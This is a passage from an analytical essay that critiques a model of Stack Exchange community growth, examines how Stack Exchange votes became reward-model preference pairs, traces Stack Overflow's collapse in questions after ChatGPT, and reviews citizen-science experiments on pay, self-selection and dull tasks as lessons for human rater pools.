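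The model also can't explain why mathematics and game development fared so differently. If f differs between them by one percentage point, as their shares of type A users do, η and δ each differ by 0.005. After tenfold growth, game development would have about 1 per cent more new questions than mathematics and about 1 per cent fewer links per new question, which are differences too small to see on a graph of monthly activity.

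### Shares of actions and shares of people

Equation 2 allows a separate check because it relates f to α, which can be measured in the network. Wu and colleagues report that α lies between 3 and 5 for most communities and treat this as support for the model. But those values correspond to f between 0 and 0.5. The mean α of 3.7 gives f = 0.26, or about one type A action for every three of type B. An f of 0.63 would require an α of about 6.4.

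Wu and colleagues answered this in advance. The 0.63, which they call *a*, is a share of users, whereas *f* is a share of actions. The two can differ widely if type B users are more active. For 63 per cent of users to account for 26 per cent of the actions, the average type B user would have to be nearly five times as active as the average type A user. That is possible on sites where the median user gave two answers and the mean was 15.8, though the paper doesn't report how many answers each type wrote.

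This reply creates a problem for the two-to-one ratio, however, because that is a ratio of people. If f and a can be as far apart as 0.26 and 0.63, an optimal f does not determine how many people of each type a community needs. Wu and colleagues try to connect the two by writing f as a multiplied by w, a factor for how often people answer. Because w is always positive, they argue, f must rise whenever a does. That follows only if w stays constant. If a rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while w falls from 0.6 to 0.5, f falls slightly, from 0.36 to 0.35. This could easily happen if, for instance, the extra type A users answer once and leave.

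Estimates of f also disagree. Wu and Janssen fitted simulated networks to the physics site and got the equivalent of f = 0.7. They also found that the highest degree on a site grows roughly as N^0.3, which implies f = 0.4 in the same model. Some disagreement is expected, because the physics figure is for one site and Wu and Janssen note that networks of limited size depart from the theoretical formula. But with estimates ranging from 0.26 to 0.7, f is too poorly known to say which side of any optimum a community is on.

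The exponents fit better under the pairing in the paper's text, where type A behaviour is preferential attachment. A mean α of 3.7 would then imply a type A share of 0.74, and a share of 0.63 would imply an α of about 4.2, well inside the observed range. But type A users would then be the ones who attract new questions, and the argument about what each type contributes would have to be reversed.

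### An average that leaves out the questions

Equation 3 contains another mistake, or at least a very odd choice. Its sum runs over the values of k from 1 to the highest degree on the site, but has no term for the number of questions at each value. Suppose a site has 90 questions with 2 links each and 10 questions with 20 each. The average question has 3.8 links, but averaging 2 and 20 without weighting them by the number of questions gives 11.

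The published exponent seems to come from counting every value of k once, including in the sums of equation 1. E(k) then rises roughly in proportion to the highest degree. In *Cut-offs and finite size effects in scale-free networks*, Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani give the standard result that the highest degree grows as N^(1/(α − 1)). Substituting α from equation 2 gives N^((1 − f)/2), which matches the published exponent. On this reading, equation 3 describes the growth of the most crowded question on the site, although Wu and colleagues present it as the expected attractiveness of a single question.

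When each value is weighted by the number of questions that have it, E(k) depends on the average of k squared. Boguñá and colleagues note that this average grows without limit only when α is 3 or less, and equation 2 puts α above 3 as soon as there is any type A behaviour. E(k) therefore levels off on a large site. The exponents become η = 1 + g and δ = h, and f disappears from both. More type B behaviour would still raise the level at which E(k) settles, so a site of any size could gain some questions from it. But the mix of type A and type B behaviour would no longer affect how growth speeds up or slows down, which is what Wu and colleagues wanted the model to explain.

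### The argument without the equations

Wu and colleagues also make an argument in words that holds without the model's exponents. Good answers to hard questions give strangers a reason to visit a site, and some of them stay to ask something. Most of what they ask is probably easy. If enough people enjoy answering easy questions, the newcomers get quick replies and the site keeps its reputation for being useful. A site therefore needs both experts to attract people and routine answerers to help them once they arrive. This argument is sensible, but it would be just as true if the best ratio were one to one or ten to one.

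The share of users assigned to each type depends heavily on how the types are defined. *QDEE* (2018), which estimated question difficulty and user expertise together, found that 3 to 10 per cent of Stack Overflow users preferred hard questions, whereas Wu and colleagues class 37 per cent as type B.

The 2016 paper assumes rather than shows the first step of its argument, that hard answers attract new questions. Its equations don't express this step either. In equation 3, new questions come from questions with many answers that failed to satisfy the searcher. The evidence elsewhere is indirect. In *How question quality drives Web performance in Community Question Answering sites*, Sha, Shi and Haller (2020) ranked 15 features of questions by how closely they tracked page views on a large site. A question's popularity online and the characteristics of its asker ranked above its difficulty.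 Page views don't measure new questions, and a hard question may bring few but valuable visitors. Still, it isn't clear that a site could gain traffic by concentrating on hard questions.

There is better evidence that a community needs different people for different jobs. In *Self- and Cross-Excitation in Stack Exchange Question & Answer Communities*, Santos, Walk and colleagues (2019) compared the first three years of 22 fast-growing sites and 22 declining ones. Their model assumes that each post temporarily raises the rate of later posts, and they used it to estimate how strongly the most active tenth of users and everyone else responded to one another. Early on, the growing sites had a small core of very active users who reacted to the whole community. Later, casual users' responses to each other became more important, as did the effect of people's earlier posts on their own later posting.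 The study grouped users by how much they posted, not by whether they preferred hard or easy questions. But if a community's needs change with age, a single best ratio is unlikely, and Wu and colleagues call their own assumption of a constant mix naive. The site with the largest increase in activity, about 758 per cent, was electronics, the 2016 paper's other example of a site with too many type B users.

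Two other pieces of work suggest what a sound model would need. Dev and colleagues used a formula that does not distinguish between types of user. They fitted it to a site's first 12 months of steady activity and forecast the next 12 with an average error of about 12 per cent of the range between the site's quietest and busiest months. A model with user types should be more accurate than that before anyone relies on it. It should also explain why users come, which is the subject of the verbal argument. *Evolution of Two-Sided Markets* (2010) models markets in which two groups each gain from the other's presence, and proves that platforms in its model settle into one of a set of equilibria. To apply this to Stack Exchange, someone would have to measure how many askers leave when answers are slow and how many arrive because of good answers.

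### What a rater pool would need

The verbal argument applies to people who rate AI output only if their situation resembles that of Stack Exchange's volunteers in four ways.

1. Contributors choose their tasks. On Stack Exchange, the balance between easy and hard work results from what people like to answer. If software deals out the comparisons, the operator can send each hard one to a suitable rater, and the balance becomes a question of staffing.

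2. Results are public. A good answer on Stack Exchange attracts strangers because a web search can find it years later. A preference comparison that goes straight into a company's training data has no such readers, however much skill went into it.

3. Good results attract new demand. Publication alone is not enough for this. A developer can release a set of excellent judgements that many researchers use, and nobody need bring the raters anything new to judge. There is a longer route, in which better judgements improve a model, the model gains users, and the users' requests supply new comparisons. But that takes months and depends on much besides the ratings, so a rater who settles a hard case has little influence on how much work arrives next.

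4. People persist in a type. An operator can recruit two routine raters for every expert only if those who start with easy comparisons mostly keep to them. If the same person does easy ones when tired and hard ones when curious, the operator can still count the actions of each kind, but there is no ratio of people to aim for. Pay and assigned quotas could also produce persistence that has nothing to do with preference and ends when the contract does.

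## Stack Overflow as a source of training feedback, and its decline after ChatGPT

Stack Exchange's volunteers have already supplied human feedback to AI systems on a large scale, mostly without knowing it. Their votes show which answers to a question readers preferred, and developers have used those votes to train reward models. The supply of new feedback has since almost stopped. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers began asking AI systems instead, starting with the easy questions. Stack Overflow's last four years are therefore close to a natural experiment in what happens when a volunteer community loses its routine work.

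### Turning votes into preference pairs

Made-to-order comparisons are expensive, so Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic looked for cheaper data that a reward model could learn from first. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they took Stack Exchange questions that had several answers and gave each answer a score:

score = log2(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

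Votes here means upvotes minus downvotes, and an answer with a negative total scores −1. Suppose a question has four answers:

| Answer | Votes | Accepted? | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Yes | log2(13) = 3.7, rounded to 4, plus 1 | 5 |
| B | 40 | No | log2(41) = 5.4, rounded to 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | No | log2(4) = 2 | 2 |
| D | −2 | No | Negative total | −1 |

Four answers form six pairs. A and B tie, so that pair has no winner. In each of the other five, the higher-scoring answer counts as preferred, and the reward model learns from the pair as if a rater had chosen that answer.

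The logarithm matters less than it seems to, because training uses only which answer scored higher, and the logarithm never reverses the order of two unaccepted answers. Together with the rounding, it turns close results into ties (30 votes against 40, for example) and determines how much the asker's opinion counts. Acceptance counts for about as much as a doubling of the votes. Answer A, which was accepted and has 12 votes, would tie with any unaccepted answer that had between 22 and 44 votes, and would lose to one with 45. There is some reason to give the asker's opinion this extra weight, since the asker has usually tried the answer and most voters probably haven't, but the amount is a guess.

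Askell and colleagues found that a reward model trained on such pairs afterwards needed fewer comparisons collected specially for it. Two years later, Meta used the same kind of data for its Llama 2 models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, list about 1.4 million comparisons by Meta's own raters and about 1.5 million from public datasets. Roughly a million of the public ones came from Stack Exchange, through a dataset that Lambert and others at the company Hugging Face had built with Anthropic's scoring rule. Volunteers trying to help programmers had therefore supplied about a third of the available comparisons by count. Meta kept the public data because it saw no harm from doing so and thought the data might stop the chatbot from exploiting weaknesses in a reward model trained only on its own raters' comparisons.

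### What the votes miss

Each preference pair drawn from Stack Exchange is inferred from many separate votes by different people, not from anyone comparing the two answers. A voter reads down a page, upvotes something useful and often leaves before reaching the end.

An answer's votes depend partly on when it was posted. The first answer collects votes while it has no rivals, and because the page lists answers by votes, an early lead tends to grow. Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of pairs from the discussion site Reddit, therefore includes a pair only if the higher-scoring reply was also the later one. A later reply that overtakes an earlier one probably did so because of its quality. Anthropic's rule has no such safeguard. However, the safeguard discards every pair in which the earlier answer was better, which is a drawback on a site like Stack Overflow, where experienced users often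 answer first.

The method also gives little weight to difficult questions, which tend to get few answers. A question with one answer produces no pairs, so a painstaking solution that nobody else could have written contributes nothing. A question with two answers produces at most one pair, while a question with 13 can produce 78. Unless developers limit the number of pairs per question, a vague request for advice can outweigh dozens of hard problems. Votes also remain after an answer goes out of date. An answer from 2012 may have hundreds of votes and recommend a software library that nobody should still use.

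The votes are still useful because they came from people who chose what to read, mostly knew the subject, and had no employer to please. They are better evidence about which answers programmers find helpful than about which are correct.

### From 207,204 questions a month to 1,442

In March 2014, the busiest month in its history, Stack Overflow received 207,204 new questions. In July 2026 it received 1,442. The developer Daniel Lockyer published the comparison that August, using the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's database, and the marketing news site PPC Land went through the full series:

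| Period | New questions | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 | |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | |

Stack Overflow received about as many questions in the first seven months of 2026 as in two days of 2016. June 2026 had the fewest questions of any full month in the series, with 1,076.

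Counts for the same month vary slightly with the date of the search because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions. Older months have had longer to lose questions, so the true fall since 2014 is probably slightly larger than the figures suggest. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a programmer's essay, gives 1,346 questions for July 2026. The evidence for later months is weak. Hermes (2026), in *The Ghost Town Graph*, puts the number at under a thousand a month in late October, but the blog account is named "hermes-bot", and the figure needs confirmation.

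Stack Overflow is close to finished as a source of new preference pairs. If every question asked there in July 2026 had produced one usable pair, the site would need about sixty years at that rate to match the roughly one million pairs in Llama 2's data. Votes from earlier years are still available, but they concern older software.

### Harder questions, but fewer of them

The questions that remain are much harder on average. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied questions about the programming language Python from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it. Four trained people used a written rubric to sort 324 questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. All four agreed on only 124, which the researchers used to check an AI classifier built on the open model Qwen3. The classifier then labeled 30 randomly chosen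 questions for each day of the five years, 54,600 in all.

| Difficulty | Before ChatGPT | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% |

The figures are imprecise. The last column adds up to only 95.6 per cent, and if it covers a single week, it is based on about 210 questions, so chance alone could move the advanced share by some seven points either way. The classifier is a bigger concern, because Han and colleagues checked it on questions clear enough for four people to agree about, which gives little evidence of its accuracy on the majority, where people disagreed. Still, it measures difficulty more directly than the number of earlier answers, which was used for the two-to-one ratio. Han and colleagues also repeated the labelling with a different open model and found a similar pattern.

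They also measured cyclomatic complexity, which counts the branches and loops in the code that people paste into their questions. Across 13 languages it rose by about 4.9 per cent relative to the earlier trend, far less than the share of advanced questions, which more than tripled. Perhaps a short piece of code with few branches can pose a very hard problem. People who have already tried an AI system may also describe the same problem in more technical language, which would make a classifier more likely to label their questions advanced. In that case, the table would exaggerate the shift.

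Han and colleagues also report that the loss of easy questions was concentrated in popular topics, on which AI models had the most training data, but the evidence for that contrast is thin. In the most popular fifth of tags (the subject labels that askers attach), the weekly trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, compared with 0.11 in the least popular fifth. Only the first change is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, and the least popular fifth accounts for about 0.2 per cent of all tag use, so any estimate for it will be imprecise.

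All these results concern shares rather than numbers of questions. The share of hard questions rose, but a rough calculation shows that their number collapsed. The calculation applies the Python shares to the whole site, which may have had a different mix, and compares the monthly average for 2022 with December 2025, the month after the study ended.

| | Monthly average, 2022 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
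| All questions | 111,000 | 3,314 |
| Basic (rough estimate) | 37,000 | 220 |
| Advanced (rough estimate) | 17,000 | 1,800 |

On these figures, basic questions fell by more than 99 per cent and advanced ones by almost 90 per cent. The conclusion that advanced questions also declined hardly depends on the exact shares. As long as they made up at least 3 per cent of all questions in 2022, their number would have fallen even if every question in December 2025 had been advanced.

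A more encouraging change in the first months after ChatGPT's release was a rise in novel questions. Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University analysed about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, counting a question as novel if its tags had never appeared together before. According to a summary of their working paper in Wharton's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, novel questions rose by 3.9 per cent, or 1,672 a month, while questions with existing tag combinations fell by 13.4 per cent, or 10,669 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9 per cent of the total, the highest share since at least 2020.

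A novel question in this sense need not be hard, since the first beginner to ask about a new library also creates a new combination of tags. But Sharma and Li found that novel questions rose in number as well as in share, which suggested that people might keep answering unfamiliar questions and leave familiar ones to AI. The rise didn't last. An increase of 1,672, or 3.9 per cent, implies a starting level of about 43,000 novel questions a month. In 2025 Stack Overflow averaged about 9,000 questions of all kinds a month, so novel questions must have fallen by at least 79 per cent.

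### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

The best causal estimate covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were Stack Exchange's mathematics sites, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The estimate measures only how much further the number of posts fell on Stack Overflow, in percentage terms, than on the other sites, so it leaves out any decline common to all five.

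The difference in logarithms was −0.163, which means that ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow by about 15 per cent on average over the period (1 − e^(−0.163) ≈ 0.15). The effect grew as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25 per cent as a lower bound because some users in Russia and China got round the restrictions, and their use of ChatGPT would have reduced posting on the comparison sites too. They did not extend the comparison into 2024, because by then good models were available in both countries and had become better at mathematics. There is no comparable estimate for the much larger losses since then.

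Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT. The number of posts a week, questions and answers combined, fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to about 2014, and the same newsletter's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes how programmers moved to videos and later to friendlier groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram. This earlier trend can explain only a small part of the decline after ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of new questions per year fell by an average of about 141,000 each year. If it had kept falling at that rate, the site would have received about 910,000 questions in 2025, more than eight times the actual figure.

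Strict moderation is a popular explanation, and probably a good one for the earlier decline. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent of which were closed, ignored or downvoted without explanation. Relations between the company and its volunteers were also poor. Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire* connects the moderators' strike over AI-generated content, which ended in August 2023, to much older tensions. But the site was strict throughout the 2010s and still received more than 1.3 million questions in 2022. Moderation could have caused the collapse on its own only if it had become much harsher in the month ChatGPT appeared. More likely, it made people quick to leave once they had an alternative. A beginner whose question was closed is unlikely to post the next one if a chatbot will answer it politely in a few seconds.

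Some of the routine work on Stack Overflow had disappeared before ChatGPT arrived. Moderators had been closing simple and repeated questions for years, because volunteers themselves thought the site was better without them.

### Who stopped contributing

Both beginners and experienced users posted less in the early decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how many the author had written before. Relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 8 per cent among people who had never posted, 22 per cent among those with between 1 and 100 earlier posts, and 15 per cent among those with more than 100. The two more experienced groups cut back more on answers than on questions. The votes that posts received changed little, which the researchers took as a sign that ChatGPT was replacing good posts as well as bad ones.

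The steady votes are hard to reconcile with a large change in difficulty, although Han and colleagues followed the site for much longer. The simplest explanation is that votes don't measure difficulty. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned that people might be asking harder questions without any change in the scores. If so, a reward model trained on the votes would not have detected the change in difficulty either.

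In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) classified Stack Overflow users by their posts in the year before ChatGPT's release. They counted users with at least ten posts as consumers if at least 80 per cent of those posts were questions, and as producers if at least 80 per cent were answers. Consumers made up only 1.2 per cent of users and producers 2.2 per cent, because about 95 per cent had posted too little to classify. In the year after the release, consumers asked less and answered more, while producers answered less.

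Part of this could be an effect of the sorting. People who ask unusually often one year tend to be closer to average the next, even without ChatGPT, and the sorting period ended the day before ChatGPT came out. Repeating the analysis with an earlier cutoff date would show how large this effect is. But the sorting can't easily explain why consumers' answers became more similar to those that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions, which suggests that some consumers were pasting in AI text despite the site's ban. It also can't easily explain why askers accepted a smaller share of consumers' answers than before but a larger share of producers'.

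That last result is relevant to the best-publicised explanation of why experts leave. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months for a working paper, *When Effort Stops Signalling*. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), he found that less established contributors tended to leave first, but departures among high-reputation users sped up and gradually closed the gap. Ching attributes this to "signal compression", in which real expertise no longer stands out because anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with a chatbot, so experts stop making the effort.

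The faster departures were observed, but the motive is Ching's interpretation. Experts might equally have left because there was less to answer, or because fewer people would read their answers. If askers could no longer tell expert answers from chatbot answers, one would also expect regular answerers to lose some of their advantage in getting answers accepted, but Kim and colleagues found that this advantage grew. Producers are not exactly the same people as high-reputation users, and experts may feel undervalued even while askers keep accepting their answers. The acceptance figures are still evidence against signal compression as the main cause of the departures.

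Other evidence suggests that the damage is greatest among newcomers. *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University. After ChatGPT's launch, newcomers to the sites whose questions AI handles best became little more than half as likely to stay for a year, while committed regulars hardly changed. This is compatible with Ching's result, because departures can accelerate from a low level while most regulars stay, and the seven communities may not behave like Stack Overflow. Newcomers matter more in the long run, since future answerers have to come from among them.

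### Why the hard questions went too

Two explanations remain for the loss of difficult questions. People may take hard questions to AI systems instead, now that these are good enough to answer them, or the community may have depended on easy questions to stay active. Sharma takes the second view of the site's traffic, most of which she says comes from routine questions. Without them, fewer people visit, fewer newcomers stay, answerers have less to do, and people with hard problems no longer expect a reply.

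The economic model in Sun's *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation* (2026) can help show whether a site is losing volunteers faster than questions. Each volunteer can handle one question at a time, so the chance that a question reaches a volunteer is the number of volunteers divided by the number of questions, up to a maximum of 1. On a site with 100 questions and 80 volunteers, the chance is 80 per cent. If AI removes 60 of the questions and half the volunteers leave, 40 volunteers face 40 questions and every question gets attention. If three-quarters of the volunteers leave instead, 20 volunteers face 40 questions and the chance drops to 50 per cent. A fall in questions alone should therefore make answers easier to get. If the answer rate falls along with the number of questions, the number of volunteers must be falling by a larger percentage.

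Answers probably fell more than questions in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated a 10 per cent fall in questions but a 15 per cent fall in questions and answers together. The margins of error are too wide to be sure, and the estimate for questions alone is not statistically significant at the usual level.

Sun's test also assumes that a question takes a volunteer the same effort on average whether it is routine or new. But if the questions on Stack Overflow became much harder, as Han and colleagues found, a smaller share of them would get answers even if every volunteer had stayed. A proper test would have to compare answer rates for questions of the same difficulty before and after 2022.

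Differences between programming languages give limited evidence about the cause of the decline. If substitution were the only cause, questions should have declined least in languages where AI had the least material to learn from. Han and colleagues found a loose pattern of this kind across 30 languages. The number of questions a language had before ChatGPT accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation in how fast its questions declined, and even the smallest languages lost questions. The whole site may have been becoming less useful, as the traffic explanation predicts, or AI systems may have learned the smaller languages well enough from other sources.

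Direct substitution still seems the more important cause. According to PPC Land's summary of Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84 per cent of respondents used AI tools in their work, and 51 per cent of professional developers used them every day. The yearly losses also grew from 41 to 73 per cent as the tools improved, although a downward spiral in the community would have accelerated losses too. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) reports that its researchers Dominik Gutt and Martin Quinn found that the switch to ChatGPT depended partly on the complexity of the question, which fits the order in which the questions disappeared.

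The loss of routine traffic probably worsened the decline, mainly by cutting off the supply of newcomers. How much it contributed is unknown, because AI took over the easy questions and then began taking the hard ones before anyone could see how a community would fare with only hard questions left. For the same reason, these years cannot confirm or refute the two-to-one ratio, which concerns only the mix of answerers. They are evidence against the hope that a volunteer site without its easy questions would settle into a smaller site for experts.

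### Where the feedback goes now

Programmers still judge answers, but they now do so in private, every time they accept a chatbot's code, run it, or complain that it doesn't work. Vincent and Pham, in an essay on AI and online communities, call this a "quasi-enclosure". Effort that would once have added to a public archive now goes into AI companies' private data. The public gets some of the benefit back through cheap or free models, but the companies can raise prices or withdraw the models at any time.

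The private records may well be better for training than the votes were. Vincent and Pham point out that coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs themselves, leave much richer traces than a chat on a web page. Such a trace can show whether a fix worked, which a passing reader's vote could not. But only the company that holds these records can check them for biases, whereas anyone could download Stack Exchange's votes, notice that early answers had an advantage, and correct for it.

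Stack Overflow's managers dispute that the site is dying. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community says that 64 per cent of respondents to its latest survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking more advanced ones and coming to verify AI-generated answers. The survey received 30,903 responses (Stack Overflow, 2026). People who have given up on the site are unlikely to have filled it in, so the true decline in visits is probably greater.

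Stack Overflow was built for answering questions. If many of its remaining visitors do come to check an AI's work, they are doing something closer to rating answers. But when a programmer compares a chatbot's answer with an old page, decides which is right and leaves without voting or commenting, neither Stack Overflow nor the chatbot's developer learns the result.

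## Experiments on pay and on dull tasks in volunteer projects

Stack Overflow's losses came too close together to show which caused the others. An experiment can separate such causes by changing one condition and keeping the rest the same. Most of the useful experiments come from citizen science, in which volunteers classify pictures, sounds or measurements for researchers. By 2018 the platform Zooniverse hosted more than 120 such projects with nearly 1.7 million volunteers (Fortson, Wright and colleagues, *Optimizing the Human-Machine Partnership with Zooniverse*, 2018).

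These volunteers' work is closer to rating AI output than answering questions on Stack Exchange is. They judge material they didn't make, one small item at a time, and there is no asker to thank them.

### Paying for planets

Volunteers on the Zooniverse project Planet Hunters look for planets around distant stars. The Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of more than 160,000 stars about every half hour. When a planet passes in front of its star, it blocks a little of the light, which causes a dip in a graph of the star's brightness called a light curve. Jupiter would dim the Sun by about 1 per cent, while the Earth would dim it by only 0.01 per cent. Stars also vary in brightness by themselves, so many dips are hard to tell from noise.

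Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, gave this task to workers on Mechanical Turk. They chose 1,000 light curves, 250 of which contained artificial dips, so they knew the right answers. They randomly assigned 356 workers to be paid for each dip marked, each light curve finished, or each minute worked. None of the payments depended on accuracy. Workers could stop at any time, up to a limit of an hour or 200 light curves.

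In a pilot, the researchers set the rates so that anyone who worked like a Planet Hunters volunteer would earn $4.80 an hour under every scheme. But the paid workers went much faster than the volunteers, and those paid per mark also marked more dips, so they averaged almost $11 an hour. The researchers cut the piece rates for the main experiment to bring hourly earnings closer together. They relied on earlier studies in which higher rates led people to do more work but did not improve its quality.

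| | Pay per light curve | Seconds per light curve | Marks per light curve | Precision | Recall | Median session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid per mark | 3.7 cents | 28 | 1.90 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 9 min |
| Paid per light curve | 3.3 cents | 21 | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 15 min |
| Paid per minute | 4.6 cents | 35 | 1.35 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 18 min |
| Volunteers | none | about 50 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.52 | |

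Workers paid by the minute spent over 60 per cent longer on each light curve than those paid per light curve. They had higher precision (the share of a person's marks that fell on a real dip) and higher recall (the share of the real dips that they found), but cost about 40 per cent more per light curve.

Workers paid per mark reported more planets than there were. Mao and colleagues had suspected that this could happen without cheating, because people may honestly see what they are paid to see in an ambiguous graph. The table may understate the effect, because its precision figures seem to cover only the light curves that had artificial dips, which would leave out false marks on the other 750. An honest worker would have earned nothing from most of those 750, which might explain why people paid per mark left soonest even though they earned the same per hour as people paid by the minute.

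Compared with the paid workers, the volunteers did better as the dips became harder to see. On the easiest light curves, their marks were less precise than those of workers paid per light curve or per minute. On the hardest, their marks were more precise than those of workers paid per light curve or per mark. Workers paid per light curve missed more of the hard dips than any other group. Workers paid a flat price per item earn less for their time when they spend longer on a difficult one, and Stack Overflow's points system has the same flaw.

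Only the comparison among paid workers is a proper experiment. The volunteers chose to join Planet Hunters, and some were keen amateur astronomers. They also used a different interface with extra questions, which partly explains their slower pace. Their steadiness on hard cases might come from the absence of pay or, just as plausibly, from knowing more about stars.

The workers' reasons for stopping bear on self-selection. Many ran into the limit or had to do something else, but a significant proportion stopped because they weren't sure their work was good enough. Some feared that the researchers would reject it, which would lower the approval rate they needed to get other jobs. Others seemed to care about the result for its own sake. Very few mentioned a target for earnings or time. So paid workers sometimes withdraw from tasks they think they are doing badly. It is unclear whether the less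 accurate workers are the ones who withdraw, because Mao and colleagues don't report how accurate the doubters were, and careful people may well have more doubts than careless ones.

### Leaving when you don't know the answer

*Quizz* (Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, 2014) makes a stronger case for self-selection. It describes a system of online quizzes, built at Google, that collected facts from people who happened to know them, on subjects including disease symptoms, film directors and pop songs. Some questions had known answers and measured how much a visitor knew. For questions without known answers, the system used the answers of visitors who had done well. The researchers recruited people through Google advertisements and did not pay them. In September 2013, 11,825 people clicked on an advertisement and 4,091 of them answered at least one question.

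Visitors who answered the most questions also got the largest share right. People were more likely to leave after answering incorrectly or when the site did not tell them whether they were right. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich concluded that those who knew little about a subject dropped out on their own.

For comparison, the researchers hired workers at five cents a question on Mechanical Turk and $5 to $15 an hour on the freelance marketplace oDesk, plus a bonus for a good score. Most did barely better than guessing but kept answering. The best of the paid workers got 68 per cent right over 40 answers, which by the researchers' formula were equivalent to 13 answers that were 99 per cent certain. At five cents each, the 40 answers cost $2, or about 15 cents per certain answer before the bonus. An equally certain answer from the unpaid visitors cost an average of 16 cents, all of it spent on advertising,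 so even the best of the paid workers only roughly matched the unpaid visitors' average.

But pay wasn't the only difference between the two groups. The unpaid participants came through Google's advertising system, which used data on how much each visitor contributed to learn to show the medical quizzes on health websites such as the Mayo Clinic's. The paid workers came from general marketplaces. In a separate test of two campaigns with the same budget, the targeted one produced 2,866 answers and the untargeted one 279. Some of the gap between paid and unpaid people must therefore come from where the researchers found them. A cleaner experiment would have recruited everyone through the advertisements and offered money to half of them.

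Even so, the difference in dropout is hard to explain by recruitment alone. Many unpaid visitors also knew little, and they left. Pay gave the workers a reason to stay whether or not they knew the answers, and a bonus for accuracy wasn't enough to make those who knew little leave.

Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich also varied what unpaid visitors saw on the screen. Showing the correct answer after each question increased the number of answers by about 15 per cent. Showing a running total of correct answers increased it by about 9 per cent, but the information that people supplied fell by about 2 per cent, apparently because the total could only rise and so encouraged visitors who knew little to keep going. This weakened the filter that made the quizzes work. Leaderboards helped at first but discouraged people later, once the top scores were out of reach. Latecomers to Stack Exchange face a similar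 disadvantage.

### Membership and money

Another experiment comes closer to separating the effect of who people are from the effect of what they earn. Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) has no complete, current list of its meetings, because its regional groups run their own websites. Software can find pages that might list meetings, but people have to check them, and Mechanical Turk workers often mistook other AA events, such as district business meetings, for regular weekly meetings. In *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation*, Rubya, Numainville and Yarosh (2020) had three groups check the pages: ordinary Mechanical Turk workers; Mechanical Turk workers who said they belonged to AA or a similar fellowship and could answer a few screening questions; and unpaid members of InTheRooms, an online community for people recovering from addiction.

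The community's members were more accurate than the ordinary paid workers, but took substantially longer to recruit, particularly as volunteers. The first two groups both worked for pay on the same site, so comparing them isolates the effect of claimed membership fairly well. The third group differed from the second in both pay and source, so the study can't separate their effects on its accuracy. Rubya and colleagues found signs that familiarity with AA helped, and the most common mistakes were ones a regular attender would be unlikely to make. They also expected members to want to help newcomers, a motive that is hard to create with pay.

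Self-selection also depends on whether people know what they are choosing. *Research as Leisure* describes a randomised field experiment on a large citizen science platform, in which some people received extra information about what a task would achieve or how much labour it needed. It reports that fewer of them took part, but that those who did contributed better work, probably because the information helped people find tasks that suited them. Judged by participant numbers alone, the change would have looked like a failure. This evidence suggests that an operator who describes the work vaguely and cheerfully to attract a large rater pool would lose some quality.

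### Empty photographs

The argument for two routine contributors to every expert also depends on at least some people needing some easy work to stay interested. Snapshot Serengeti, a Zooniverse project, was an unplanned test of this. Its volunteers identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania. About 70 per cent of the photographs show no animals, because moving grass also sets off the cameras.

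*Snapshot Serengeti an unexpected discovery*, from MICO, a research project that worked with Zooniverse, describes an experiment meant to please volunteers by showing them more of their favourite animals. Some users saw 50 random images, while others saw 30 random images and 20 that contained their two favourite species. Surprisingly, the second group left sooner and classified fewer images. The extra animals had also reduced the share of empty images to about 42 per cent, and the researchers noticed that the users who classified the most had seen about 80 per cent empty ones. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, since anyone who looks at many random images ends up near the overall share. But the team had been planning to remove empty images to save volunteers' time, so it had reason to check whether they affected how long people stayed.

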